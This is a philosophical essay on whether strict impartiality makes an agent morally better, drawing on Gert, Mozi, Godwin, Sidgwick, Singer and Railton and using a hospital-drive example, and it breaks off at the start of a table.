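# Whether treating everyone impartially makes an agent more moral

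## What impartial treatment is, and what "more moral" can mean

In moral philosophy, impartiality means making a decision without regard to who gains or loses by it. Partiality means giving some people more weight because of one's relation to them, as parents and friends do. Almost everyone is often partial and sees nothing wrong with it. Yet most people also believe that no person's life matters more than another's, and that a judge who rules for his cousin because of the family tie has failed in his duty. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about how these beliefs fit together.

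People disagree partly about what sort of agent to admire. Some hold that someone who gave nobody special treatment, including family, friends and neighbours, would be morally better than an ordinary person. Others hold that such an agent would lack something, because loyalty and special obligations are part of being good. Special obligations are duties that a person has to particular people, and not to everyone, because of a relationship, a role or a past act. The question also applies to language models, which are AI systems that learn from text, answer questions and can carry out tasks. A language model has no family, but its makers have to decide whether it should favour anyone.

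A simple case makes the answers easier to compare. A woman has time to drive only one of two people to hospital. Her sister would gain 10 units of benefit from the lift and a stranger would gain 11, where the units stand for whatever makes a life go better, such as pain avoided or years added. The woman knows both figures, has promised nothing to either patient, and is using her own car and her own time. Her choice affects nobody else. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* (2010), Brad Hooker follows the philosopher John Cottingham in holding that the duty to favour one's own people covers only one's own resources. A civil servant who gives a contract to a friend gives away something that does not belong to him. The woman's case would also be different if she were driving an ambulance for work, because the ambulance would not be hers.

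The gap between the two gains is deliberately narrow. If the gains were equal, someone who counted only benefits would have no reason to leave the sister behind. If the gap were enormous, few people would favor the sister. Hooker, for example, thinks it wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade. He sees a large grey area between the clear cases and admits that its boundaries are also unclear.

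### Impartial toward whom, and in what respect

The most widely discussed definition of impartiality comes from the philosopher Bernard Gert. In *Impartiality*, Gert (2005) calls an agent impartial toward a group in a given respect if and only if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members gain or lose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She cares for her children equally, so she is impartial in respect of care with regard to those five. But she is partial in the same respect with regard to all the children in her town, because she gives her own children care that she doesn't give the others. On the hiring committee, she is impartial between candidates. This is very different from her impartiality between her children, because she chooses a candidate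 on merit, and merit should not determine which of her children she feeds.

So we can't say whether someone is impartial without specifying in what respect and toward which group. Gert gives two examples. A teacher may grade exams impartially but still call on boys more often than girls. Two baseball umpires may both be impartial between the teams, while one, who enjoys high-scoring games, favors batters and the other favors pitchers.

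Calling someone impartial in this sense is not praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity, and who may be impartial about their jobs and religions. In its other example, a father who has repeatedly promised a family heirloom to one of his two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is impartial but wrong, because the father ignores his promise.

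Choosing the group to treat impartially is a harder problem. Gert argues that because impartiality presupposes some group, it makes no sense to look for an impartial method of choosing it. Kant confined the group to moral agents, the beings who have moral duties, while Jeremy Bentham included every creature that can feel. An agent who "favours no one" has already chosen a group, on some basis other than impartiality.

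Gert thinks morality requires impartiality only about breaking moral rules, such as those against killing, deceiving and breaking promises, because people can manage that much. A person can refrain from killing anyone, but nobody can relieve pain impartially for all moral agents, since there are too many of them and help has to reach some before others. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, require impartiality wherever anyone's interests are at stake. Their ideal is impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's well-being equal weight when deciding whom to help.

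Impartial beneficence is narrower than impartiality in Gert's sense. In the hospital drive example, a driver who tosses a coin between the two patients is impartial between them, and so is a driver who takes whichever patient would gain more. Only the second driver practises impartial beneficence, and people usually have that kind of driver in mind when they argue about whether an impartial agent is a better one.

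### Consistency, rules and equality

Gert thinks the common explanation of impartiality as treating like cases alike is false, though he reports that almost all philosophers accept it as trivially true. His counterexample is an umpire who feels aggrieved because he is convinced that nobody appreciates umpires. The umpire switches between the widest and narrowest strike zones the rules allow every three innings (the strike zone is the space through which a pitch must pass to count against a batter who does not swing). He does not care which team gains. He is a bad umpire who treats like pitches differently, but he is completely impartial between the teams.

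An agent can be perfectly consistent and still thoroughly partial. For example, a mother might put her own children first and accept that every other parent may do the same, so she claims no privilege that she would deny to others. Philosophers call a judgement like hers universalizable, which roughly means that she is ready to endorse it whichever person in the situation she happens to be. In its weakest form, universalizability is just consistency, meaning that she holds her own conduct to the standard she applies to other people's.

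Consistency of this kind is easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a racist can have it, if he sincerely believes that members of one race matter more and that everybody, including the people who lose by it, ought to agree. A more demanding version requires that he would in fact endorse the view from any position he might occupy, and he almost certainly would not. But few moral judgements of any sort would pass that test. A mother who puts her own children first does better than the racist, since she could still do so in the place of any other parent, though she might not endorse the view if she were an orphan. Kant's version replaces this psychological test with a logical one, that a person can will the principle as a law for everybody without contradiction. Philosophers have long disputed whether a duty to help others follows from that, and most moral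 philosophers doubt that so formal a requirement could yield anything as demanding as impartial beneficence. So a person can have favourites without making an exception of herself.

Applying a rule impartially is a different matter. For Hooker, it means letting only the distinctions that belong to the rule guide one's decision. He describes a man named Ivan who has to divide rewards in proportion to people's contributions. "Contribution" is vague, and Ivan counts strength for more than planning. His reading is reasonable, but he chose it because he likes strong people more than clever ones, so he does not apply the rule impartially. Under another rule, people should spend their own time and money on friends and family rather than strangers whenever the benefit would be about the same. A woman can apply this rule impartially too, for instance by not leaving out the cousin who bores her.

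Hooker uses rules like this one against Gert's definition. Gert could answer that the woman has applied a rule impartially but has not treated her friends and strangers impartially. Hooker would rather broaden the notion of impartial treatment, so that a manager who pays more productive workers more, regardless of how much he likes them, counts as treating the workforce impartially. That is a natural way to talk about managers, but it is less natural for the woman, who would count as impartial between friends and strangers even though she always helps her friends. Gert's possible answer avoids that result.

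Equality brings in two further ideas, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated in "The DeFunis Case", an essay in The New York Review of Books. DeFunis had applied in 1970 to the University of Washington's law school, which rejected him although his grades and scores would have got him in as a member of certain minority groups. Dworkin distinguished a right to equal treatment, which is a right to the same share of some opportunity, resource or burden, from a right to treatment as an equal, which is a right to the same respect and concern as anyone else. Citizens have a right to equal treatment in voting, where each gets one vote, but nobody has such a right to a place at law school. An applicant can demand that the school give his interests full weight when it sets its standards, but a larger gain to the community may still outweigh his loss.

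Dworkin argued that treatment as an equal is more basic than equal treatment, using the example of a parent with two children and one dose of a drug left. One child is dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would give the children equal chances but would not show them equal concern.

It is less clear what equal concern requires when the cases are less lopsided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument of the philosopher John Taurek with a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five. On Taurek's view she should toss a coin, because otherwise the one has no chance. The coin toss is meant to express equal respect here, whereas for Dworkin's parent it showed a lack of it. The same encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about William Godwin's fire, in which a rescuer leaves a chambermaid to die for the sake of an archbishop's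 future readers. In the hospital case, the driver cannot help both patients equally, since only one gets the lift. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether she can take her sister and still treat the stranger as an equal.

### Everyday conduct and the rules behind it

Hooker also describes a man named Stephan, who campaigns for a moral code because it will benefit his own group. Once people have accepted the code, he applies it to everyone without exception. Stephan applies the rules correctly, but he was partial in choosing them.

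Hooker looks for impartiality in three places: in how people apply rules, in whether "impartial benevolence" directly guides their daily decisions, and in how they assess the rules themselves. Philosophers often use a simpler division between first-order impartiality, which is impartiality in everyday conduct, and second-order impartiality, which is impartiality in choosing or justifying the rules of conduct. For example, a parent may favour her own children under a rule that someone with no stake in the matter could approve. Her conduct is then partial at the first level, but its justification is impartial at the second.

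Hooker thinks second-order impartiality, the impartial assessment of rules, requires more than relying on agent-neutral reasons, which are the same for everyone, and leaving out agent-relative reasons, which depend on who the assessor is and how other people stand to her. He grants that doing so is an improvement on open favouritism. But he imagines someone who ranks moral rules by how well they serve the best songwriters, though she writes no songs and has no songwriter among her family or friends. Her reasons are agent-neutral, yet she might end up excusing songwriters from helping anybody, which is hard to accept. Requiring equal concern for everyone would rule out her approach. Hooker regards the utilitarian kind of equal concern, on which equal benefits count equally whoever gets them, as the most obvious form. He concedes that impartiality alone cannot settle whether benefits to the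 badly off should count for extra.

Strict impartialism is the view that agents should be impartial in all their conduct. Fundamental impartialism is the view that partial conduct is acceptable only where impartial principles justify it. Rule consequentialism, which selects rules by their overall results, and contractualism, which selects them by what everyone could reasonably accept, are both of this type. Partialism is the view that some partiality is morally good and needs no impartial justification. These positions do not correspond exactly to the schools of ethics. According to Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, some utilitarians think the strictly impartial perspective is the only tenable one, while others defend some partiality as a means to the greatest welfare. The Aristotelian tradition defends partiality by appeal to the virtues, including those involved in friendship.

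Almost all partialists give impartiality some role. A parent who thinks family ties are central to morality will still want to be fair between her own children. A partialist and a fundamental impartialist may also live in exactly the same way, favouring the same friends, and disagree only about why this is permissible. Only strict impartialism directly recommends having no favourites.

### Permitted, required, admirable

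"All right" is too loose, because it doesn't distinguish partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires, as Lange does in *The Ethics of Partiality*. If partiality is only permitted, the driver may take either her sister or the stranger, but if it is required, she wrongs her sister by leaving her behind. One can hold that morality includes permissions to be partial, requirements to be partial, both, or neither. Lange thinks that most people intuitively accept both. As an example of a permission, he suggests that one may give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger.

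Whether an agent without favourites acts wrongly depends on whether morality ever requires partiality. If morality permits partiality but never requires it, she does no wrong by always choosing what is impartially best. If it sometimes requires partiality, her policy will eventually lead her to wrong somebody close to her.

What people admire does not exactly match what is impartial or what is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that loyalty to family, community or country is commonly considered a virtue, and a virtue can go beyond what anyone could demand. Someone who gives up a month's leave to nurse a friend may have no obligation to do so, and people admire her for it. Parents who feed their own children do what they must and earn no special praise, though people would be appalled if they stopped.

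### Ways of being morally better

Calling one agent morally better than another can mean at least four things. She may do the right thing more often. She may have better motives and a better character. She may judge more reliably, both about the facts and what someone ought to do. Or her conduct may produce better results.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. An official who sends aid exactly where it will save the most lives, but does it to win a medal, produces excellent results from a poor motive. A father who cannot believe that his son is a thief, whatever the evidence, may be loving, but he is a poor judge of what his son has done. Good results can also conflict with right conduct. In a stock example, someone can prevent five murders only by committing one. If she commits it, fewer people die, but she does a grave wrong on any view that forbids murder outright.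 Act consequentialists see no such conflict, because they hold that the right act is always the one with the best results, but even on their view someone can do the right thing from a poor motive, as the official does.

Counting right acts does little to settle whether the partial or the impartial agent is more moral, because the two sides disagree about which acts are right. When the driver takes the stranger, a strict impartialist counts a right act, and someone who thinks she owed her sister the lift counts a wrong one. Results are easier to agree on. Over a hundred such evenings, a driver who always took the stranger would produce 1,100 units of benefit, and one who always took her sister would produce 1,000. A partialist can accept those totals but will deny that the extra hundred units make the first driver a better person. The partialist may add that in real life, unlike in the stipulated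 case, the sister would remember being passed over.

Character is harder to assess, since people who agree about everything the driver did may still disagree about whether she is fair-minded or cold. Reliability of judgement can be partly checked, at least where it concerns facts. The case supplies the figures 10 and 11, but a real driver would have to estimate them, and one who loves her sister might overestimate her sister's gain as 15 when it is 10. Some philosophers take the standard of moral judgement to be the verdicts of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and unbiased. Such an observer would not make that mistake, but would also lack the driver's relationship with her sister.

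## The case that the impartial agent is the better one

Strict impartialists think the driver should take the stranger to hospital, and that she is a better person if she is the kind who would. The oldest developed argument for a similar view comes from China. Mozi was active from the late fifth to the early fourth century BCE, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* calls him the first major intellectual rival to Confucius and his followers. He probably didn't write the book named after him, so some of its arguments may come from his followers, the Mohists.

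The Mohists' central doctrine is *jian ai*, which older translators rendered as "universal love". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mohism prefers "inclusive care", because *ai* in these texts usually means a dispassionate concern for someone's welfare. Mozi starts by observing that large states attack small ones, the strong oppress the weak, fathers lack affection and sons neglect their parents. He traces all of this to people who hate and injure others, whom he calls partial. He argues that if every ruler regarded other states as he regards his own, none would attack. He wants to cure bad fathers and bad sons too, so he did not mean to abolish the family.

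### A guardian for the family

Mozi answers the complaint that inclusive care is no use in practice with an argument about which kind of person to prefer. In *兼愛下* (Chinese Text Project, translated by W. P. Mei), he imagines two men who both act exactly as they speak. One thinks he cannot care for a friend as he does for himself, or for the friend's parents as he does for his own, so he does not feed his friend when the friend is hungry or bury him when he dies. The other thinks he should treat his friend and his friend's parents as he treats himself and his own parents, and he does.

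Mozi then imagines someone who is leaving for a war or a distant court, may never return, and must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of the two men. Mozi thinks nobody would be foolish enough to choose the partial man, not even someone who objects to inclusive care. He concludes that people who reject the doctrine in argument contradict themselves by following it when they choose who will look after their families. He repeats the argument with two rulers in a year of plague, one who puts his people before himself and one who leaves them to starve.

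The traveller's choice is easy because the partial man is so bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists contrast inclusive care with having no concern for other people at all, and never seriously consider caring for everyone but caring more for some. The choice is therefore a false dilemma. A woman who would save her own children first, but keeps her promises and treats visiting children well, might be a perfectly good guardian. The traveller's brother might be even better because he is partial to this family.

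A strictly impartial guardian could even be a risky choice. If he always did the most good he could, he would feed the traveller's children only when no hungrier children lived nearby. The traveller wants a guardian who treats his own family well and will treat the traveller's family the same way, so he is asking him to take on a special obligation. Mozi's impartial man does seem reliable in this way, since he feeds his friend and nurses him in sickness, but a man can do this for his friends without caring equally for everyone.

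The argument also starts from the partial concern it is meant to overcome, since the traveller chooses for his own family's sake. This is not a fallacy, because Mozi is addressing opponents and can use a motive they have without approving of it. But the argument shows only that people who love their families have a reason to want other people to be impartial. Someone can consistently want every other motorist to drive slowly while wanting to drive fast himself, unless he also thinks that everyone must follow the same rule.

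Mozi's charge of contradiction needs that extra premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Mohists assumed it because they saw every such choice as one between *dao*, ways of life for the whole society. With that premise, the argument tests which code people would want everyone to live by. The test is respectable, but a code that required guardians to look after their charges as they look after their own children would pass it too, and would leave parents free to put their children first the rest of the time.

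The guardian argument shows that a person who cares about outsiders is safer for them than a person who doesn't. Partialists should admit that this is a real merit, but it doesn't follow that such a person is the better father or friend. The argument is much stronger for rulers, whose job is to look after everybody, and the Mohists expected only rulers to work equally for all.

The Mohists thought inclusive care was compatible with family duty. Mozi answered the objection that it would make for bad sons by arguing that a good son wants other people to be kind to his parents. He can bring this about by being kind to theirs first, because people return what they receive. Later Mohists held that one should care equally for everyone but benefit some people more, depending on the relationship. Mencius, a Confucian critic, nevertheless equated inclusive care with renouncing one's father.

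### Godwin's fire

William Godwin was stricter about impartiality than the Mohists. In the first edition of *Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a rescuer at a fire who can save either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, or a chambermaid. Fénelon is just conceiving his book *Telemachus*. Godwin reckoned that the book had since cured thousands of readers of some error or vice, and that each of them had gone on to improve other people's lives, so the rescuer should save Fénelon. He added that the chambermaid herself ought to prefer Fénelon's survival to her own.

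He then supposed that the chambermaid was the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor, and held that this changed nothing. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that could overturn "the decisions of everlasting truth". The rescuer's mother might be a fool or a liar, he argued, and being related to him would not change that.

Without the rhetoric, the argument has two premises: justice requires us to prefer the life that does more for the general good, and a woman's life does not do more good because she is my mother. It concludes that her being my mother is no reason, as a matter of justice, to prefer her. The second premise is nearly right, apart from whatever extra good she does through her family. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise, which already excludes any special claim a mother might have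 on her own son.

Asking about the pronoun "my" doesn't by itself support that premise, because the word often makes an obvious moral difference. I have to pay a debt, and my neighbour doesn't, because the debt is mine. Godwin needs to show that having a mother is unlike having a debt, and he tried to answer the thought that a son owes his mother for her care. He argued that a benefactor deserves respect for her benevolent disposition, which has the same merit whether she benefited me or somebody else. That is a good account of whom to admire, but a less convincing one of whom to repay. If two people are equally generous and one of them lent me money, I don't discharge the loan by paying the other.

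Godwin was not satisfied with the book and, according to Thomas's *William Godwin*, changed it substantially for the second edition. In later editions the chambermaid became a valet, and the rescuer's wife or mother became his brother or father, but the verdict stayed the same. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)* reports that he came to count inattention to feeling and private affections among the first edition's errors, which the encyclopedia connects with his strict Calvinist upbringing. In the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799) he wrote that domestic affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with a strong sense of justice.

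Godwin retreated less than it seems, because he changed his view of the just person more than his view of the just act. He could now admire a man who loved his father dearly while still thinking that the man should leave his father in the fire.

### From equal importance to equal reasons

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, offered a more careful route to impartial beneficence in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that two principles were self-evident and that together they yielded a third:

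1. From the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual is no more important than the good of any other.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, so far as her efforts can attain it, and not merely at a particular part of it.
3. Therefore each person is bound to regard anyone else's good as much as her own, except where she judges it to be smaller, or less certain for her to know about or to bring about.

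The exception in the conclusion often lets a mother attend to her son, because she usually knows what he needs better than she knows what a child in another country needs. But Sidgwick's principle gives her son no extra weight, so if she learned that her money would certainly do more good abroad, she would have to send it there.

Many people who would never leave their mothers in a fire will accept that everyone's good is equally important, and that my toothache does not matter more than yours merely because it is mine. The claim about what a rational being is bound to aim at is harder to accept. The philosopher Thomas Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from the universe's point of view, and that people can imagine taking that point of view. But in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asks whether that point of view should dominate practical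 reasoning, or whether the fact that "we each have our own life to live" gives people separate reasons.

Suppose two novelists each have one free year. Each can accept that the other's novel would be just as good for the world and still have a special reason to write her own. In the terms of the wider debate, they agree about the agent-neutral value of the novels but have different agent-relative reasons. Equal importance rules out such reasons only if we also assume that reasons for action come only from impartial importance, which is more or less what Sidgwick's second principle asserts.

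Nagel's questions show that somebody can deny the principle without conceit, and without claiming that her own family is objectively special, though they don't prove that the principle is false. Sidgwick found it just as hard to deny that a person may reasonably put her own happiness first, and he never reconciled this with the principle to his satisfaction.

Strict impartialism is easier to defend if it is a claim only about what morality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sidgwick might have meant only that people are *morally* bound to aim at the general good. The driver could then still have a good non-moral reason to take her sister. But this reading also makes the answer less interesting, because an impartial agent would be more moral by definition, and we would still have to ask whether she was the sort of person one has most reason to be.

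### The drowning child

Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) tries to get a demanding conclusion from premises that most people already hold. On the way to work you pass a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it. You can wade in and pull the child out, at the cost of muddy clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you ought to. Singer explains this judgement with a general principle and then applies the principle to famine:

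1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money that they would otherwise spend on things of no comparable importance, such as new clothes they don't need.
4. Therefore they ought to give that money.

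In Singer's argument, "ought" means a duty, so a person who buys a coat instead of donating the money does something wrong, as he would if he let a child drown in a pond to keep his coat dry. Most people regard the donation as generous and think no worse of someone who buys the coat.

Critics usually point out that the child in the pond is nearby while the famine is far away, or that you may be the only person at the pond while millions of people could give to famine relief. Singer denies that either difference matters morally. Distance used to make it harder to know what people needed and to get help to them, but it does not make a death less bad. And if a dozen people stood around the pond doing nothing, you would still have to save the child.

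That seems right about a single rescue, but it is less clear that we can learn much from it about a lifetime of rescues. Saving one child from a pond takes an hour and ruins a suit. Someone who passed another drowning child every morning would never get to work, and many people who are sure about the first child become unsure about the thousandth. Singer's principle requires us to keep giving until we would be sacrificing something comparable, which he described as the level at which giving more would cause as much suffering to oneself or one's dependants as it would relieve. He also offered a milder principle, under which we must help only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant, and he thought that even this would change rich people's lives a great deal.

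The argument touches partiality where it mentions dependants. The original pond case does not ask anyone to choose between a stranger and someone they love. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons, when the fees would buy medicine for a stranger's child, does face that choice. If he owes his daughter something as her father, he could accept Singer's principle word for word and argue that failing her would be a sacrifice of comparable moral importance. To rule this out, Singer has to measure the sacrifice by how much the daughter would suffer, and count her suffering the same as anyone else's. The pond case doesn't establish that this is the right measure. Its implications are still uncomfortable, because most of what well-off people buy is not something they owe to their children.

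Singer's work gave rise to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much practical good as they can. Many of them give large sums to the charities they judge most effective. Kokotajlo, who claims no expertise in Chinese philosophy, compares the movement with Mozi's in a set of notes titled *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*. Both movements survey the world's problems and then look for the most useful thing to do about them.

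Impartial giving is easier to adopt than the philosophy behind it. Someone can pledge a tenth of her income, send it wherever it will do the most good, and freely spend the rest on her family. In Gert's terms, she is impartial with respect to her donations and partial in most other respects. A strict impartialist would welcome the donation but ask what justifies stopping at a tenth.

### Whether this demands too much

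People have long found this kind of life unattractive. Kokotajlo quotes a passage from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, about Mohists who wore rough clothing and drove one another to labour until they had no flesh left on their calves. The Mohist texts mostly give examples that resemble ordinary decency, such as helping neighbours in need, so the passage may describe the followers' zeal more than the doctrine's demands. Act consequentialism is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who follows it may not accept a pleasure for herself if she could give a slightly larger one to a stranger, or even to an enemy.

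The objection that impartial morality is "too demanding" covers several complaints. One is that it requires too much sacrifice. Another is Bernard Williams's. He thought that certain projects and commitments make a person who she is, and that a morality requiring her to drop them whenever doing so would produce more good overall attacks her integrity. James Griffin argued that natural partiality limits what people can will, and that because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, morality cannot require acts beyond normal human motivation.

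Some impartialists accept that impartiality demands a lot of people. They argue that if the arguments for it are sound, the conclusion is true even though it is inconvenient, and that people who profit from an arrangement are poor judges of how much it would be fair to ask of them. They can add that a less demanding morality is easier only for the people who could have helped, since a child without medicine still has to endure a great deal under it. Many also suspect that feelings in favour of kin are leftovers of evolution and deserve little weight as evidence.

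This is a serious reply to the objection that impartiality demands too much, and the point about the child is hard to answer. The reply is weaker against Griffin, because it assumes that people could live this way if they tried. Almost anyone can donate more than they do now, but far fewer people could walk past their own mother in a fire. Defenders of a theory that requires both need to explain why the second is a duty at all. Impartiality also may not have to be so demanding, since Kantians give everyone equal standing without requiring anyone to maximize the general good.

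Other impartialists separate what is right from what deserves blame. Sidgwick held that people should praise and blame when doing so has good results, as with any other act. Blaming a man for saving his mother might do harm, since people who love their mothers usually do a lot of good. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a woman called Clare can benefit her child or give a much larger benefit to a stranger, and she chooses her child out of love. Parfit argued that a consequentialist could hold that Clare acts wrongly but deserves no blame, because she acts from motives that it would be wrong for her to lose. Peter Railton and R. M. Hare developed related accounts of how impartial principles can justify partial dispositions.

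Judging acts separately from agents makes strict impartialism much easier to accept, since a person can fall short of it every day without being wicked. But if Clare has the best motives a person could have, and acts wrongly because of them, then the agent who always does the right act need not be the better agent. An impartialist who answers the demandingness objection this way can still hold that the impartial act is right, but gives up much of the case that the impartial agent is better.

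David Brink has suggested another response, that morality is this demanding but people sometimes have good reason not to do what it requires. This fits naturally with the narrower reading of Sidgwick. Most consequentialists would find it an odd defence, though, since they did not offer their theory as something people could easily set aside.

### The driver who takes the stranger

On Godwin's view, the driver in the hospital case should take the stranger, because the stranger would gain 11 and the sister 10, and nobody else is affected. Sidgwick's principle has the same result, and his exception for uncertainty doesn't apply because the driver knows both figures. A little uncertainty could change this. If she thought there was only a 90 per cent chance that the lift would help the stranger, the expected gain would be 9.9, and impartial beneficence would require her to take her sister.

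Singer's principle is harder to apply. The driver can prevent the stranger's loss only by letting her sister lose 10, and a loss of 10 is surely *comparable* to a loss of 11. The principle requires her to take the stranger if "comparable" means at least as large, but not if it means roughly as large. The first reading is the one that fits Singer's remark about giving until the suffering on both sides is equal. The later Mohists might well have told her to care equally for both patients and drive her sister. So strict impartialism depends on two claims, that a stranger's life matters as much as a sister's and that a difference of one unit is enough to decide whom to drive.

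None of this yet shows that the driver who takes the stranger is a good person. She might do it because she dislikes her sister, or because she feels nothing for either patient and finds it easiest to go by the larger number. In both cases she does what Godwin recommends, but an impartialist need not admire her. The ideal is someone who cares about the stranger as much as most people care about their sisters. That goes further than Mozi's impartial man, who is described only as treating his friend as himself and his friend's parents as his own. The ideal driver still cares about her family, but she recognizes that the stranger may well be somebody's brother, and that her being related to the other patient is no reason for him to go without help.

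Few people can feel that for everyone, so the claim about character usually has to be weaker. *Contesting Ren in Classical Chinese Philosophy* quotes an old story about Fu Tun, a Mohist leader whose son had killed a man. The king ordered his officials to spare the son, but Fu Tun answered that Mohist law required death for killing, and he put his son to death. The narrator remarks that a son is what a man is most partial to, and calls Fu Tun impartial for enduring the loss. Fu Tun was applying a law without exceptions, which is different from adding up benefits, but the narrator praises him as someone who loved his son and would not let that love decide the case. Susan Wolf and others have doubted that people so devoted to morality make attractive models, and Fu Tun is clearly open to that objection. But an agent who loves some people more than others, and overrules that preference when she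 acts, is the more plausible version of the impartial agent. Godwin was describing such a person by 1799, when he had accepted domestic affection but still thought Fénelon should be saved from the fire.

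## Impartial principles that let people favour their own

Few impartialists have wanted people to live as Godwin recommended. Most are fundamental impartialists, who think that a mother may put her own children first as long as a principle that privileges no one's family permits it. They disagree about what that principle is. Consequentialists argue that the world goes better when people have favourites. Kantians and contractualists argue that a person can favour her friends while still respecting everyone else as an equal. Both arguments often permit an ordinary driver to take her sister to hospital, but they support different conclusions about a driver who is very good at helping strangers.

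### Partial people and the general good

John Stuart Mill gave a short version of the argument from results in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that only about one person in a thousand can ever benefit the public, and that everyone else can increase happiness by attending to the few people their conduct affects. This was easier to believe before ordinary people could pay for a stranger's medicine from home, and Singer disputes it in his argument about famine.

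In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the utilitarian R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as that parents should look after their own children, and the feelings that go with them. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, counting each person's equally. Hare imagined an "archangel" with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which could do all its thinking at the critical level. Ordinary people would do badly if they tried to imitate it, because they lack time and information and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is best for everybody. Hare concluded that they should mostly trust their intuitive principles, and save critical thinking for choosing those principles and for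 cases where they conflict. In his view, people thinking critically would endorse parental love as one of the dispositions human beings should have.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes the psychology of such people in more detail, beginning with John, an attentive husband whose friend praises how well he cares for his wife, Anne. John replies that people should help each other when they are well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else, and that marriage would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. All of this may be true, but Anne might be hurt to hear it, because she might have hoped that he looked after her partly for her own sake. Railton calls John alienated, meaning that his affections have become separated from his reasoning about what to do.

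Railton's remedy is to separate the standard of right action from the method of making decisions. A subjective consequentialist tries to work out, for every choice, which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and it leaves open how people should decide. Railton gives the example of a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. He improves when he becomes absorbed in the game for its own sake, though he would have abandoned this approach if it had made him play worse. A "sophisticated consequentialist" has a similar attitude to the general good. She wants to lead the life that does the most good and is willing to stop calculating wherever calculation gets in the way.

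Juan, another husband Railton describes, seems to be someone like this. He says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in the greatest need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. Juan meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition because he usually acts for Linda's sake but would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

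Railton then gives a harder case, in which Juan and Linda live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he pays for an extra trip to see her. He knows that the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam for a well in a drought-stricken village, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. On Railton's view, the trip is the wrong act. But to stay at home and donate the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become more cynical and self-centred and do less good over his whole life. Juan may therefore have the best character available to him, even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing knowingly. Railton softens the verdict by noting that calling an act wrong in this sense only means that a better one was available.

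Most people who admire Juan will think he was right to visit his wife, but they can't say so on Railton's theory. It justifies Juan's partial character more than it justifies the visit. This position is consistent, because someone can recommend a habit that sometimes leads to bad choices, as when a person who reacts quickly in emergencies occasionally reacts badly. But it is a more modest defence of partiality than it first appears.

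*The Alienation Objection*, on a website devoted to utilitarianism, contrasts sophisticated consequentialism with another answer to Anne's complaint, the "subsumption strategy". On this view, a utilitarian can care directly about particular people as part of caring about everyone, because the general good consists largely of what is good for Anne and other individuals. This could make John a warmer husband, because he would want Anne to be happy for her own sake. But it would not by itself make him partial to her, since he would have the same reason to want everybody else to be happy for theirs.

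How much favouritism the argument from results supports depends on human psychology. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, thinks it fairly safe to assume that people do more good overall if they care too deeply about their families to sacrifice them readily. Children also need someone committed to them to learn to notice other people's needs and see why they matter. Woodcock regards this as the best consequentialist argument for partiality, but he doubts that it could justify spending lavishly on distant friends while strangers are in desperate need. A person may need a few close relationships to stay sane and useful, but she probably doesn't need a wide circle of friends.

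### Helping the people one knows best

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends favouritism on the grounds that people can usually predict how their acts will affect a small, familiar group better than how they will affect strangers. A woman choosing a birthday present knows that her brother plays the guitar and hates football, but she would have to guess what a stranger likes. Nobody can be certain what her acts will lead to, so a consequentialist has to go by probabilities. Jackson thinks that someone who wants to do as much good as possible may therefore do best by concentrating on a few people, and that she will form close relationships with them as she does so.

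Unlike Railton's defence of Juan, this argument can make the partial act itself the right one. In the hospital drive, suppose the driver knows how much each patient would gain if the lift helped, but not whether it will help. The expected benefit of driving each patient is the possible gain multiplied by the chance that the lift will help. She knows which clinic has her sister's records and which drugs her sister cannot take, but almost nothing about the stranger.

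| What the driver knows | Sister | Stranger | Larger expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
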